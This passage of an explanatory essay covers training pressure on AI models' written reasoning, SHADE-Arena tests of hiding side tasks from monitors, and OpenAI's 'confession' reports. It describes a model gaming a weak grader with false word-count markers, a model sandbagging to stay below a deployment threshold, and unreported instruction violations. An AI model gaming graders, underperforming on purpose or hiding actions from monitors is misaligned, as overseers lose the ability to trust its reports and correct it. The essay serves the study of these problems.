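| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

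The estimate for Mythos Preview fell, but the list of affected models grew. Anthropic wrote that it had believed almost all sources of exposure were gone and had then found more.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two other lapses. Anthropic exposed Claude Opus 4's reasoning to the reward because it had not decided whether to avoid doing so. A separate error exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01 per cent of episodes for Opus 4.6, concentrated near the end of training. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, estimates that a few hours of work could have uncovered the larger error and a couple of weeks could have produced a fairly reliable check.

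Redwood suggests inspecting 100 random examples of what the reward code received. If 8 per cent of episodes are faulty, the chance of finding at least one among 100 is over 99.9 per cent. If 0.01 per cent are faulty, the chance is only about 1 per cent. Redwood also proposes changing the reasoning, leaving everything else the same, and checking whether the reward changes. This test works better for rare errors because a program can run it on far more episodes.

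It is unclear how much harm the exposure did. In April, Anthropic said it did not know whether the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. When the researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, its performance did not drop. This is good evidence that the model was not using a private code on those problems, but the test cannot show whether the original reasoning left anything out.

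Another test, SHADE-Arena, measures whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. On transcripts with long reasoning, the success rate rose from about zero for earlier models to 3.8 per cent for Mythos Preview. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic concluded in August, based on SHADE-Arena, that the exposure had substantially damaged the model's monitorability, but it saw no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful. Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors, which may account for some of the rise. Separating the two causes would require a second training run without the error.

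Later models can also inherit the effects of earlier pressure. Anthropic notes that Mythos Preview learned from the transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Fixing the reward code therefore does not remove habits already in the training transcripts.

Redwood Research guesses that the main pressure on the reasoning of Anthropic's models comes from ordinary grading of answers, rather than from these accidents. It suspects that the models do not distinguish sharply between the reasoning and the answer, and sometimes do their thinking in the answer, so grading answers also teaches them how to write their reasoning, an effect called parametric spillover. If this is right, most of the pressure would remain even if developers never graded the reasoning.

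Anthropic tried a different precaution when it added training tasks to discourage Mythos Preview from gaining unauthorised access and taking destructive shortcuts. Those tasks rewarded the model only for avoiding the behaviour, not for completing the work. The model would have gained nothing by misbehaving covertly, so the penalty did not conflict with a task reward, unlike in the experiments by Drori and colleagues.

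### A separate report after the answer

Another approach is to accept that training may change the reasoning and add a separate explanation with its own reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a *confession*, a report that a model writes after its answer when a system message asks for one. In it, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

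A separate reward model grades the report on whether the list is complete, whether the assessment is accurate and whether it covers the uncertainties. The grade affects only the report. If a model cheats on a test and then admits it, the model keeps the reward for the answer and also earns the reward for honesty. With s for the report, h for its reward and b′ for the corresponding baseline, the arrangement corresponds to the update

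$$(r-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(c,a\mid x)\;+\;(h-b')\,\nabla\log\pi(s\mid x,c,a)$$

As in reward targeting, a term is missing, because h does not multiply the gradient for the reasoning and answer. If it did, training would favour behaviour that makes a high-scoring report easy to write. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that flagrant, deliberate misbehaviour should be the easiest to confess with convincing evidence. Including the missing term could therefore even reward such misbehaviour.

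However, the same model writes the reasoning, the answer and the report, so training any one of them can still change the others through parametric spillover. For example, training the answer to please a grader might make the reports more flattering, and training the reports to be honest might make the answers more candid.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. Averaged over the tests, the model broke an instruction and failed to report it in 4.4 per cent of cases. This is a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unreported must be higher. If the model had broken instructions in 20 per cent of cases, for example, it would have failed to report 22 per cent of its violations. Most of the unreported violations involved ambiguous instructions or mistakes that the model had not noticed.

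### Why admitting a shortcut can pay

The report's grader can make mistakes too, so a model might learn to deceive it, but Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is likely to earn more reward. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming problem has a 10 per cent chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50 per cent chance, so training favours the trick. A false report might also fool its grader half the time, but the code contains evidence for an honest one. If the grader accepts the honest report more than half the time, training favours admitting the trick.

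An OpenAI experiment supports this argument. One weak model graded both the answers and the reports on writing tasks with strict word counts, such as alternating between sentences of 12 and 18 words. The grader was bad at counting, and the model being trained learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. As training continued, the grader became less accurate at spotting such violations, but the reports became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every violation. Checking a sentence that a report points to is much easier than finding the fault unaided.

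Word counts are a favourable case because anyone can check them by counting. OpenAI also describes the work as a proof of concept with limited computation and data.

OpenAI found that confessions worked even when the model produced its answer without any written reasoning, so they can remain useful where written reasoning fails. But a confession covers only a fixed set of questions, and Barak and colleagues accept that a model might answer them honestly without revealing a problem nobody thought to ask about. Free-form reasoning has a better chance of exposing such a problem.

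### What happened and why it happened

A report can correctly describe what a model did and still be wrong about the cause. Barak and colleagues found an example in a test of *sandbagging*, deliberately performing below one's ability. The model had learned from its instructions that scoring above 50 per cent would prevent its deployment. In borderline cases, it admitted submitting wrong answers but not that it did so to stay below the threshold. A newer version of confession training appeared to make the reports worse on this test, although on most others it made the model more likely to name the bad behaviour as a failure.

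The argument for honesty also explains why it is harder to train a model to report causes honestly. A sentence with the wrong number of words is visible in the transcript, so an honest report of it has a better chance of convincing the grader than a false one. But the transcript often doesn't establish why the model wrote a wrong answer. If an accurate reason and an invented one are equally likely to convince the grader, they earn the same average reward, so training doesn't favor the accurate one. Similarly, reversing the "black wings" score didn't change the task loss.

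Tests with hints support the same conclusion. Barak and colleagues measured how well monitors could detect influences such as a hint or a bias when given a model's reports instead of its reasoning, or in addition to it. In many cases, monitors with reports did worse than monitors with the reasoning, though in some the reports helped. A hint can influence an answer without the model breaking any instruction, so the report format gives the model little reason to mention the hint.

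Barak and colleagues hope that a model has an advantage over an outside observer because it can draw on the internal activations that produced its answer when it writes the report. They have not yet tested whether this access makes reports more accurate. One possible test would compare a model's reports on its own transcripts with its reports on another model's transcripts.

A commenter on a repost of the article by Barak and colleagues objected that a model may learn to write what a human reader would conclude from the visible evidence. Such a report would be accurate about any fault a person could spot, so it would earn the same reward as a truthful one. When the model had done something people would miss, the report would include no problem, and checking that would be as hard as checking the original answer. Another commenter replied that a pretrained model may already have an honest way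 of answering that rewards could strengthen even if some were mistaken. A third responded that the mistakes would not be random, because imitating a human reader would earn the reward whenever the truth did, and also when the grader wrongly rejected the truth.

Models also appear to know little about their own tendencies. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared how models behaved with what they predicted from an abstract description of the situation. The correlation was 0.04 for direct self-reports, which also understated harmful behaviour. It was 0.16 when the question did not concern the model itself, which suggests that the little the models could predict applied to AI assistants in general. A confession is easier because the model can read the transcript and does not have to predict anything. But when the transcript does not show why the model acted as it did, the model may likewise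 rely on a general idea of why AI assistants behave as they do.
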